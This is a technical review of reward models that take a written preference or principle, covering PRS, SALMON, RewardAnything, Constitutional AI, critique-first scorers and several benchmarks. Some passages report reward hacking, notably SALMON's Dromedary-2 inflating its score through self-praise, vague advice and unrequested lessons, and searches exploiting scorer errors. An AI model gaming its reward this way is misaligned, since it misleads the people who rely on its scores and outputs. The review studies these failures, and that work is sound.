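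The experiment started from Llama 2 13B, tuned on ordinary conversations, and ran three rounds of training, each with 10,000 new questions. GPT-3.5 wrote a different preference for each question, based on what someone in a randomly chosen profession might want. The system drew sixteen responses per question, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to reproduce it given the question and preference. Rand omitted the preference from both sampling and training. When the best revision scored higher than the best draft, PRS also trained the model to produce that revision from the draft and the critique.

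The evaluation used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives win rates against three OpenAI models. When the test prompt included z, it was the same request for detailed, in-depth answers used in the sampling experiment.

| Training samples | z in test prompt | Against davinci-3 | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
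| None beyond the initial tuning | yes | 79.61% | 51.26% | 22.11% |
| Rand | no | 80.40% | 49.75% | 23.37% |
| Rand | yes | 82.60% | 59.05% | 30.81% |
| PRand | yes | 85.07% | 64.32% | 39.20% |
| PRS | yes | 86.89% | 72.36% | 43.22% |

Comparing the rows shows how much each change contributes. Against ChatGPT, including the preference at test time adds 9.3 points, having it in the prompt during sampling and training adds another 5.3, and the revision stage adds 8.0. The preference text thus accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total gain. Against GPT-4, its share is about four-fifths because the revision stage adds only 4.0 points.

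These figures are rough because the ChatGPT and GPT-4 comparisons used about 200 questions, which leaves each win rate uncertain by six or seven points. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the PRS model's answers to the PRand model's 58% to 42% on AlpacaEval, and PRS also won on two other sets of prompts. But on the harder AlpacaEval 2, which was included in the first version of the paper and dropped from the revised one, Ye and Ng reported 7.39% for Rand, 8.41% for Rand with z added at test time, 10.01% for PRand and 9.70% for PRS. Those results also show a benefit from the preference text, but none from revision.

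More rounds of training also helped PRS and PRand, but not Rand, which was trained on unguided samples. Ye and Ng had GPT-4 compare each model with the initial model given the same preference. Between the first round and the third, the win rate rose from 72% to 80% for PRS and from 69% to 75% for PRand. For Rand, with z added at test time, it went from 67% to 66%.

PRS also trained the model on revision examples, so comparing it with PRand does not isolate the effect of better samples. Without those examples, the model's later sampled answers earned lower rewards and began to get worse in the third round. That test measured sampling with revision, so it does not show how much the extra examples helped single answers.

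### Humour, brevity, keywords and safety

A request for detail is a poor test of steering, because many users and scorers like detail anyway. The trained models were also tested on five other kinds of preference, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4 had written twenty phrasings of every preference, such as "I prefer my information served with a chuckle", and one was added after each question. This time GPT-4 was also told which kind of preference applied, and it picked the answer that fitted it better. Each figure below is the win rate of the method named first.

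| Preference | PRS against PRand | PRS against Rand with z | PRand against Rand with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous tone | 59.0% | 64.7% | 51.5% |
| Professional tone | 50.5% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| Clarity | 50.5% | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| Thoroughness | 55.0% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Conciseness | 53.5% | 43.0% | 44.0% |

With 100 questions, a win rate can easily be off by ten points in either direction. None of the differences between PRS and PRand is large enough to rule out chance, although PRS does better in all five comparisons. Training with preferences has a clearer advantage over training without them, except when the user asks for brevity.

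Answer lengths help to explain the exception. The PRS model wrote an average of 199 tokens when asked to be concise and 508 when asked to be thorough, compared with 176 and 379 for the Rand model. The PRS model changed its length more in response to the request, but its answers were longer than the Rand model's in both cases.

In the summarisation test, the preference specified a summary of at most three sentences focused on three given keywords. The score was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. The initial model averaged 22.8 without the keywords and 26.8 with them. Further training raised the average to 28.5 with PRand's samples and 29.0 with PRS's, a small but statistically significant difference. The gain from adding the keywords overstates the benefit of stating a preference, because GPT-3.5 had extracted them from the same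 reference summaries used for scoring, so the model received part of the answer along with the preference.

The researchers tested toxicity with prompts from ToxiGen, which are designed to elicit hateful statements about groups of people. The Rand model produced toxic text 3.9% of the time. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for a considerate and safe response cut this to 0.3%. The PRand and PRS models, given the same kind of sentence, both reached 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the added sentence, and revision made no measurable difference.

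### Two-stage search with no preference

The paper's most prominent results come from experiments without a stated preference. Ye and Ng ran best-of-N on two general tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with newer models and a different reward model, ArmoRM. They left out z and the critique, so the system showed the model its best draft and asked it for improvements. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

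| Model and test | One answer | Rand, best of 32 | PRS, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Large, Arena-Hard | 70.4% | 79.1% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arena-Hard | 55.7% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2 72B, Arena-Hard | 46.9% | 63.9% | 65.4% |

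Ordinary best-of-32 improves on a single answer by 8 to 17 points, and the second stage adds another 1 to 4. With sixteen samples, two of the three Arena-Hard gains from the second stage were at most 0.3 points. Revision therefore adds some benefit, but much less than having a scorer choose among many answers. These runs provide no evidence about written preferences.

### A scorer that never read the preference

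PRS defines its scorer as R(x, z, y), but the instruction-following comparison of sampling methods used R(x, y), in which the reward model, UltraRM, scored responses without the preference z. Ye and Ng explain that UltraRM already scored detailed answers higher, so its input did not need to state that the user wanted them. They advise anyone who wants high rewards to "understand and articulate the internal preference of the reward model".

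The preference z is supposed to describe what the user wants, but that advice makes it describe what the scorer rewards. PRand's higher rewards show that a model scores better when its prompt contains a hint about the scoring. This effect of written guidance is useful for generating training data, but it doesn't show that the system can serve a user whose preferences differ from what the scorer rewards.

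The win rates have a similar weakness. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval answers, and UltraRM was trained on GPT-4's feedback. The paper also cites earlier work showing that more detailed answers do better on AlpacaEval. The prompt, the reward model and the test all favored detail, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

The training runs are harder to interpret because the preferences varied from question to question. The pseudocode gives z to the scorer, but the paper doesn't explain how UltraRM would have used it. If UltraRM ignored z, it would tend to choose one of the more detailed of the sixteen answers even when the user wanted brevity. Training on those choices would teach the model a loose idea of "concise". That would explain the longer answers and the losses to Rand, whose training did not involve that word. Ye and Ng did not test this explanation.

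In the example with references, a scorer of this kind would conflict with the rest of the system. The drafting prompt, the critique and the revision prompt all contain the user's request for brevity, but the reward model's scores determine which draft is revised and which answer is returned. If it gives detailed answers higher scores, the brief revisions that result from the critique can be discarded.

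Ye and Ng warn that PRS may be susceptible to reward hacking and leave the remedy to further research. The concern is reasonable because PRS selects twice and draws its revisions from a different distribution than its drafts, so the limit on how far best-of-N can move from the original model doesn't apply to the final answer. When Yu and colleagues used a weaker reward model with their own method, its accuracy fell slightly at large budgets, and they suspected that the search had started to exploit the reward model's errors.

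A direct test would compare the scores with human ratings across revisions. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes such a test for essays. One language model writes and evaluates the essays, human raters use the same criteria, and a significant gap between the two sets of scores counts as reward hacking. The main PRS evaluations used GPT-4 instead of human raters. A sounder version of PRS would also need a principle-following reward model for scoring.

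## A reward model that reads the preference: RewardAnything

PRS gave the user's preference to the model that wrote the answers, but in its main comparison the reward model never received it. A principle-following reward model takes the preference as input and produces a score S(P, Q, X), where P is the principle, Q the question and X the response. This has the same form as the earlier R(x, z, y), with the principle P in place of the stated preference z.

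Because the reward model takes the principle P as input, it can reverse its ranking of the same two responses when P changes. It learns to do this only from examples in which the correct ranking depends on P, so the first task is to produce such examples.

### SALMON, the first instructable reward model

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained what they called an instructable reward model. They began with an instruction-following version of LLaMA 2 70B. For each of 9,800 prompts, this model wrote two responses, A and B, then answered a multiple-choice question about which better satisfied a given principle. The preference score for that principle was the difference between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B". Language models tend to favour one position, so the researchers presented the responses in both orders and averaged the results.

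Each training example combined the two responses with several randomly chosen principles, some negated. The label was the response favored by the principle with the largest preference score. Suppose the preference scores favor A by 2.0 for concision and B by 0.4 for honesty. With both principles in the example, the label is A. If the concision principle is negated, the label becomes B. The prompt and responses are the same in both cases, so the reward model can predict the label only by using the text of the principles.

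This recipe has two weaknesses. When principles conflict, the one with the clearest difference determines the label, even if a user cares more about another. The negated principles are also odd preferences for a user to have. For example, the opposite of "concise" in SALMON is a response that avoids answering the question. Such examples teach a reward model to recognise bad answers on request, but not necessarily to rank a good long answer above a good short one.

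Sun and colleagues then used the reward model in reinforcement learning to train an assistant called Dromedary-2, with three randomly chosen principles for each prompt. In early runs, the assistant raised its score without improving by giving general advice instead of solutions, praising its own answers, and adding lessons nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote one new principle against each habit, instead of following the usual practice of collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model.

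They tested the remedy for self-praise on pairs of responses from a public set of human preferences, after adding a sentence that praised the response. Under principles about helpfulness, the reward model picked the better response only 17.3% of the time, far below chance. Under principles that, for example, discouraged a response from commenting on itself, it was right 89.8% of the time. On the original pairs, without the praise, the new principles lowered accuracy only from 72.1% to 69.8%.

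The effect on a trained policy model was much smaller. Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 70B briefly under three sets of principles and gave it a multiple-choice test. Helpfulness principles raised the helpfulness score from 90% to 92%, harmlessness principles raised the harmlessness score from 91% to 93%, and honesty principles raised the honesty score from 77% to 80%. The honesty principles also raised the helpfulness score to 92%, so the steering was not very selective.

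### One question under two opposite principles

SALMON left open whether a reward model could follow a wide range of principles absent from its training. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this ability and a reward model designed to pass it. An example in its software package contains a question about how to learn Python effectively and three answers. The table adds an opposite principle and invented scores from 1 to 5 to show how a faithful scorer should rate the answers.

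| Answer | "Clear, concise, and helpful" | "Detailed, with every step explained" |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence naming a tutorial, daily practice and a forum | 5 | 3 |
| A long numbered plan | 3 | 5 |
| "Learn Python by coding." | 2 | 1 |

The first two answers swap places, but the third stays last because it helps nobody. A scorer that ignores the principle and always prefers detail would order all three pairs correctly under the second principle and two of three under the first. Its accuracy would be 83%, even though its one error is on the only pair whose order depends on the principle. Accuracy well above 50% on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a scorer follows instructions.

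In one evaluation, RewardAnything scored answers against an unusual principle, which asked for gentle teasing. The prompt asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 1 out of 5 to a sober refusal that listed legal alternatives, 2 to a playful answer that also listed tools for the theft, and 4 to a joking refusal that proposed an "Earn It Heist". The top-scoring answer joked about distractions and disguises before advising against theft. The sober refusal contained none of the teasing the principle asked for, though a parent or a shop owner might rank it first.

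### Rankings from four judges

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand, in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. For example, one content principle favours relevant examples, and one style principle favours clear language without jargon. They used 150 principles for training and kept 50 for their test, RABench. The training and test prompts came from different collections.

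For the test, ten language models answered each prompt, with instructions to follow the principle. Some did this better than others, which produced a range of answers to rank. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then acted as judges. Each scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle and ranked the whole list. The training data came from a similar process and contained about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

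The judges often disagreed, so an algorithm took the longest run of answers from one judge's order that enough of the other judges supported. In the paper's example, three of the four judges had to agree, and a tie counted as agreement. The published pseudocode then puts the disputed answers at the end of the list and takes all the scores from the judge whose order supplied the run. So an answer that one judge ranked high and another ranked low can end up last, even if it deserves a place in the middle.

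RewardAnything receives the principle, the prompt and all the answers at once. It writes its reasoning, then the scores, then a ranking from best to worst. Comparing ten answers in pairs would take 45 model calls, while RewardAnything needs one. This makes it practical for reinforcement learning, where the scorer has to evaluate many answers to each prompt.

### Training by GRPO

The starting point was Qwen3-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. Here the task was to evaluate a list of answers under a principle, and the model wrote 20 complete evaluations of each list. A formula graded each evaluation against the judges' consensus. GRPO then turns the grades $r_i$ into advantages:

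$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If four attempts earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean is 0.7 and the advantages are about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training makes the tokens of the first attempt more probable and those of the last two less probable. A cap limits how much any probability can change in one update, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference version. Because attempts are compared within the group, training doesn't need a second network to predict the average reward.

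The grade has two parts:

$$r = 0.15\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.85\, r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The format reward checks that the evaluation contains reasoning, that software can parse the output, that no answer is missing, and that the scores agree with the ranking. The accuracy reward compares the scores and the ranking with the consensus, and penalizes serious mistakes more. If the consensus scores for three answers are 5, 2 and 1, it penalizes swapping the first two more than swapping the last two. It also gives partial credit for a score close to the consensus, so the model gets a useful signal even when it rarely matches the consensus exactly.

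### RABench and the ablations

RABench has 1,002 rankings, which contain 31,806 pairs. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%. Skywork-Reward, a standard reward model of about the same size, ordered 63.0% correctly. Another standard reward model, FsfairX, reached 71.4%, about the same as Qwen3-8B before the extra training. As in the Python example, a model with a fixed taste can order many pairs correctly.

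GPT-4.1 was also one of the four judges behind the consensus, so its score partly measures how well it agrees with its own earlier judgments. RewardAnything was trained on the same judges' rankings, though for other principles. Skywork-Reward had neither advantage. It is therefore better to compare versions of RewardAnything that differ in only one respect.

| Version | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
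| Full method | 81.9% |
| Without the format reward | 78.5% |
| Accuracy reward for exact matches only | 78.2% |
| No reasoning before the scores | 73.9% |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 71.3% |
| No principles in training or use | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

Removing the principles lowers the score by 14.5 points, which is the most direct evidence that the reward model uses them. Without them, it still scores 67.4% on this test by judging general quality alone.

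Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the consensus directly, left it nine points worse than before. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model memorised its examples. Another possible reason is that the model learned to skip reasoning, since the examples contained only scores and rankings. The full method loses eight points when it has to score without reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation.

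RM-Bench, an existing test of reward models, has a hard setting in which the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long and nicely formatted. Yu and colleagues gave every scorer a principle that put factual accuracy ahead of length and presentation. They reported that RewardAnything scored 86.4% overall, the best result in their comparison, and 84.4% in the hard setting, where Skywork-Reward scored 52.6%.

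*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group running RM-Bench's public leaderboard found an error in RewardAnything's overall score. The reported number was an average over individual examples, whereas the benchmark averages over its four subject areas. The corrected score is 83.1%, slightly below the 83.9% of RM-R1, a larger model that writes its own criteria before it scores. RewardAnything no longer ranks first overall, but it still leads in the hard setting, where pairs set accuracy against length, with 81.5% against 76.7%.

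### What makes a principle easy to score by

The hard setting of RM-Bench is also useful for testing how a principle is worded, because every pair forces a choice between correctness and length. Yu and colleagues varied the priority between the two. RewardAnything reached 82.5% accuracy when the principle considered only correctness, and 81.6% when it put correctness first and used length to break ties. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave both equal weight.

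A second experiment compared principles at three levels of clarity. The vaguest was "Good responses are preferred." A more specific one, that good responses should be accurate and detailed, did worse. The principle that did best put the same aims in order and added a rule for the difficult case, that a correct short answer always beats a wrong detailed one.

It makes sense that the plain list of aims did poorly on this test. If one answer is accurate and the other is detailed, "accurate and detailed" gives each a point and doesn't decide between them. Mentioning detail may even add weight to the wrong answer. A user who wants short answers with sources has the same problem, because sources add length. The user could instead write "Give at least one source for each main claim, then keep it as short as possible", which puts sources for the main claims ahead of brevity when the two conflict.

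The right level of detail also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues built a principle-following scorer and tried using "accuracy of information" for everything instead of choosing a principle for each type of question. Its score fell from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench and from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The second drop is difficult to interpret because the principle they had chosen for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", which has little to do with reasoning. Evidently, a principle can raise a benchmark score without accurately describing what people want.

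These experiments cover a few phrasings on one or two benchmarks. Yu and colleagues leave it to later work to determine how much small changes in wording matter and whether someone could deliberately write a principle that misleads the scorer.

### Training Qwen3-8B with one principle

A scorer that accepts new principles could remove the need to collect preference data for each new application. Yu and colleagues tested this with one long principle about safety, under which a model should refuse harmful requests, refuse as few harmless ones as possible, and be gentle and offer alternatives when it has to refuse. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, using RewardAnything's scores as the only reward. They supplied no example answers or comparisons, and the principle was not among the original 200.

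The evaluation used XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones (such as "how do I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe ones. The trained model refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the original Qwen3-8B. It still refused most of the unsafe ones, and more of its refusals were warm and offered an alternative. In a general test of writing quality, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model and of a Qwen3-8B trained in the same way with a Skywork reward model.

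The change in the style of refusals is the most convincing result, because the principle specified it and a standard reward model would have been unlikely to produce it. The gain in general quality is less certain, because GPT-4.1 helped set the rankings used to train RewardAnything. The published comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to put the same principle in Qwen3-8B's prompt without any training. In the PRS experiments, one sentence in the prompt accounted for nearly all of the reduction in toxic text.

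### Who decides the right order

One objection to RABench is that language models decide the right answers. If the four judge models misunderstand "encouraging tone" in the same way, a scorer earns points for making the same mistake.

Yu and colleagues had two annotators judge whether each ranking in the test reflected the principle, and kept only the rankings that both approved. The annotators agreed 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57. Kappa is lower because the annotators approved most rankings, so they would often have agreed by chance. If both approved equally often, the figures imply that each approved about 85% of the rankings and that about 79% were kept.

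This check removes obvious mistakes, but it does not show that people would have produced the same rankings, because the annotators saw the proposed order first and only had to find it acceptable. No humans checked the training data.

PrincipleBench, by Wang and colleagues, is an independent test labelled entirely by people. It has 487 pairs of responses and covers seven principles, including clarity, factual accuracy and the absence of repetition. Three annotators had to agree that one response satisfied the principle and the other did not. RewardAnything chose the correct response in 73.5% of pairs. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, which does not take the principle as input, scored 89.5%.

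Several things make this result less damning than it looks. The Bradley–Terry model was much larger, and Wang and colleagues had trained it on data from the same source as the test. They also counted RewardAnything as right only if it chose correctly with the responses in both orders, while order can't affect a model that scores responses one at a time. Finally, the seven principles all favor qualities that everyone wants, such as clarity, accuracy and a lack of repetition, so a scorer can ignore the principles and lose little accuracy. PrincipleBench has no pairs that two sensible users would rank differently.

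RewardAnything does fall short of the requirement about order. On JudgeBench, it was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second, even though the order has nothing to do with the user's preference. Shuffling the list and averaging several evaluations would reduce the problem, but it would take more than the single call that makes listwise scoring efficient.

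Wang and colleagues' own scorer avoids the problem by evaluating one response at a time. It asks whether the response satisfies the principle, and the score is

$$\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

The scorer produces a single token, which takes less than a tenth of a second, while scorers that reason first take more than ten seconds. The training principles came from comments that more than 7,000 people wrote about responses. A language model turned each comment into short principles, each marked yes or no, such as "includes inline comments: no". The researchers kept only the principles on which the annotators' comments agreed, about 100,000 out of 1.2 million. This scorer reached 91.6% on PrincipleBench, only two points above the Bradley–Terry model that is given no principle. The small margin again suggests the test measures general quality more than steerability.

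### Instructions with several requirements

Two benchmarks from 2026 test scorers on standards closer to what users write. Neither includes RewardAnything, so they show how hard the task is for scorers in general.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions with an average of five requirements each. For 247 of them, a system message sets requirements that take priority over what the user asks for later. A single language model wrote eight responses to each instruction, so that differences in style between models would not reveal which response was better. People marked whether each response met each requirement, except where a program could check it. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. This rule avoids having to rank the requirements, for example by deciding whether a missing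 source is worse than an extra paragraph.

The judges ranked the responses, and their score was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. With a checklist of the separate requirements, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609, and people scored 0.755. Ignoring ties, that means about 80% and 88% of pairs were in the right order. The strongest judges tested date from late 2025, so the gap may be smaller by now.

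Wen and colleagues also had judges compare responses without the checklist. The eight dedicated reward models were tested only in this version, and none averaged above 0.14. The next table gives τ for the instructions with a system message.

| Scorer | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.555 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.523 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.415 | 0.208 |
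| Qwen3-32B | 0.352 | 0.035 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | – | 0.039 |
| RM-R1 32B | – | −0.032 |

The reward models' input included the system message, but their rankings were close to random. They had learned in training which responses people generally like, but this was of little use here because all the responses to an instruction came from the same model and were similar in quality. Putting a standard in the input is not enough to make a model judge by it. Some judges keep scoring by their own definition of safety even when the prompt gives a different one.

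The checklist helped the weaker judges most. Part of the improvement may come from a difference in method, because judges with a checklist scored one response at a time, while judges without one compared pairs. Even so, the pattern fits the finding about wording, since a scorer has less to work out when the principle is already divided into separate questions.

Judges were better at recognizing when a response met a requirement than when it didn't. They were also more accurate on length and format than on style or suitability for a situation. A scorer is therefore more likely to judge "under 100 words" correctly than "suitable for a nervous beginner". If the user wants the second, it helps to add specific requirements that are easier to check, such as no unexplained terms and one step at a time.

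### The value of knowing one person's standard

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the written standard more directly. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that records each person's earlier questions and a short list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. In one workplace example, the list includes communication with a supervisor. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the list and one that avoided it. For meeting the person's needs, human raters gave the answers that followed the list about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

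In the main test, the scorers did not see the written list of what the person wants. Gemini 3 Flash did best, choosing the right answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the topic. Most reward models scored between 60% and 72%. When Gemini 3 Flash received the list and the person's history, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

The gain may be smaller for answers from an unknown source, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote these answers from the same lists, which made them easier to match. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, averaging 4.3 to 4.7 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the others. This helps to explain why scorers given no information about the person still did much better than chance.

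Giving reward models the person's raw history instead of the list made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the history into a written list of likely wants. With that list, accuracy returned to its earlier level and often exceeded it, but stayed far below what the true list achieved. A scorer can use a short explicit statement more easily than the evidence someone might infer it from, which is a good reason to let users write the statement themselves.

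*AdaPRA* (2026) extends scorers of this kind from single answers to long data-science tasks carried out by AI agents. Its scorer receives a written rubric and can revise it during the task. This may help when the original rubric omits something, but a user who wrote "no more than one page" would want to know if the scorer had changed that limit.

Choosing between two prepared answers is also easier than improving the answers a user receives. Ma and colleagues tested this with best-of-16, using a small policy model and six ordinary reward models that did not see the lists. A judge with the true lists scored the selected answers. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, InternLM2 1.8B, selected the second-best answers of the six. Across all six, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the selected answers was only 0.26. This is an improvement on earlier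 benchmarks, as Ma and colleagues say, but a correlation of that size from six models is a poor basis for choosing a scorer, so it is safer to test a reward model on best-of-N before using it that way.

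## Critique before scoring: from Constitutional AI to DeepSeek-GRM

RewardAnything was eight points less accurate when it had to score responses without reasoning first. Ordinary reward models always score this way, so they have to compare the response with the standard in a single pass. A model that writes a critique first can use everything it has written so far as input. If it writes that the second paragraph of an answer repeats the first, it can use that observation when it rates the answer for concision.

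Such critiques are especially useful when the standard is a sentence. "Concise, with sources" does not specify how many words are too many or which claims need a source, so the scorer has to decide both for each answer. A critique also lets the user see those decisions.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without human labels marking harmful answers. They instead wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a model that human feedback had already made helpful, but that also helped with harmful requests.

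In the worked example from Constitutional AI, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. A second prompt tells the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. Its critique is that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. A third prompt tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revision advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. This revision replaces the original answer in the conversation, so the cycle can repeat with another randomly drawn principle. The researchers then trained a model on the last revisions so that it would give such answers without a critique.

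The principles also guided reinforcement learning. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle. One principle that Anthropic (2023) quotes begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and favours what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. A reward model trained on both sets then scored the assistant's answers during training.

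Written reasoning helped at both stages. On 438 test comparisons, larger models picked the better answer significantly more often when they reasoned before choosing. Bai and colleagues also report that revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first. In the PRS experiments, critiques did not consistently help, perhaps because "find what is illegal here" tells a model more about what to look for than "be informative and creative".

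The final reward model doesn't take principles as input, which is a drawback for someone with a personal preference. The principles shaped its training labels, so changing one requires new labels and retraining, and the change then applies to every user. SALMON later put the principles in the reward model's input.

### Reward models that criticise first

A reward model can also take a critique as input along with the response. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models critique responses for instruction following, correctness and style, and gave the critiques to reward models. The reward models became more accurate and needed fewer human comparisons, but another model had to supply the critiques.

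In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) combined critiquing and scoring in one model, called CLoud. CLoud has the usual scoring layer but can still write text. It writes a critique, then computes a score from the question, the response and the critique.

The training critiques came from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. CLoud learned to imitate them, then wrote its own critiques of the training responses, which were used to train its scoring layer. Using CLoud's own critiques mattered because the scoring layer sees only those in use. Training it on the larger model's critiques instead lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version and 3.0 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

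On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, CLoud beat ordinary reward models by 4.7 points at the smaller size and 5.8 at the larger. The gain was smaller when the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 responses, where CLoud raised the win rate by 1.8 and 0.9 points, respectively. Part of that gain may come from CLoud agreeing with the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, because CLoud was trained on critiques written by that model and the ordinary reward models were not.

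Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, introduced Critic-RM, which trains a reward model on its own critiques, without a stronger teacher. They had Llama 3.1 70B write ten critiques of each response in a training pair, each with a provisional score, and kept only critiques whose scores agreed with the human preference between the two responses. In the best version, the model then ranked the remaining critiques and trained on the top two. This version reached 90.5% on RewardBench, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model and 87.6% for CLoud, all trained on the same preference data. More than half of the gain over the ordinary reward model came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to 94.1%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly.

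CLoud and Critic-RM can both write several critiques of a response and average the resulting scores. This helped CLoud only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.7 points. For Critic-RM, using 32 critiques raised the overall result from 90.5% to 91.0%. DeepSeek later found that CLoud's scores hardly moved even when its critiques changed a lot, which suggests why the gains are so small. CLoud might therefore write that an answer is far too long without lowering its score much.

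Neither system takes a user's written standard as a separate input, and Ankner and colleagues left the use of written rubrics to future work.

### Criteria written for each question

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the scoring layer. Its reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, outputs only text, and software extracts the scores from that text. The main version is built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model. DeepSeek-GRM reads the conversation and all the candidate responses, then writes a list of criteria with percentage weights, an analysis of the responses, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response.

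In one example, a student asks for an expansive review of behavioural neuroscience before an exam, with the core information explained through analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM writes these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Depth of analogies and metaphors | 30% |
| Coverage of the core information | 30% |
| Clarity and organisation | 20% |
| Engagement and appeal | 20% |

Its analysis describes both responses as thorough but favours the second for its analogies, and it scores them 8 and 9. The benchmark's label also favours the second, whereas an ordinary reward model built on the same language model scored the first higher. Here the criteria covered what the student asked for, although 40% of the weight went to qualities the student had not mentioned.

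The percentages are less exact than they look, because the model writes the overall score directly and no software calculates it from them. In a programming example from the same paper, two of three evaluations list weighted criteria for the code, but then break down their scores under the standard prompt's headings instead (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance).

Writing criteria still helps. Without them, DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy on four reward-model benchmarks falls from 69.9% to 67.5%. But a model not trained to write criteria may gain little from its own. In a preliminary experiment on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without criteria and 75.9% with its own. It scored 77.8% when given only the criteria that had led to the right choice, but this overstates achievable accuracy because selecting those criteria required the correct answers.

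### Training on the verdict

Liu and colleagues call their training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. It begins with fine-tuning on evaluations from an earlier DeepSeek model, which evaluated each set of responses three times. The researchers discarded evaluations in which the model picked the wrong response. They also discarded questions it got right all three times, because those were too easy to teach much. For some questions, they also put the right answer in the prompt and asked for an evaluation that reached it. When given this hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

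The other stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method used for RewardAnything. The model writes four evaluations of the same responses to a question. An evaluation earns +1 if it gives the highest score to the response that the training data prefers, and −1 otherwise. If all four earn +1, every advantage is zero, so the question provides no training signal.

Unlike RewardAnything, DeepSeek-GRM gets no reward for a tidy format. A fairly strong KL penalty keeps its format stable instead. With a weaker penalty, its accuracy tended to collapse on some kinds of question, including ordinary chat.

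Fine-tuning alone gave DeepSeek-GRM an average accuracy of 68.8%. Reinforcement learning without the selected evaluations gave 68.7%, and the two together gave 69.9%. An ordinary reward model with the same base and compatible training data reached 68.6%, so the overall advantage of writing critiques before scoring was small. The ordinary model was better at predicting crowdsourced human preferences (68.3% to 64.7%) and at recognising correct solutions, but DeepSeek-GRM did much better on a benchmark that includes many comparisons about harmlessness.

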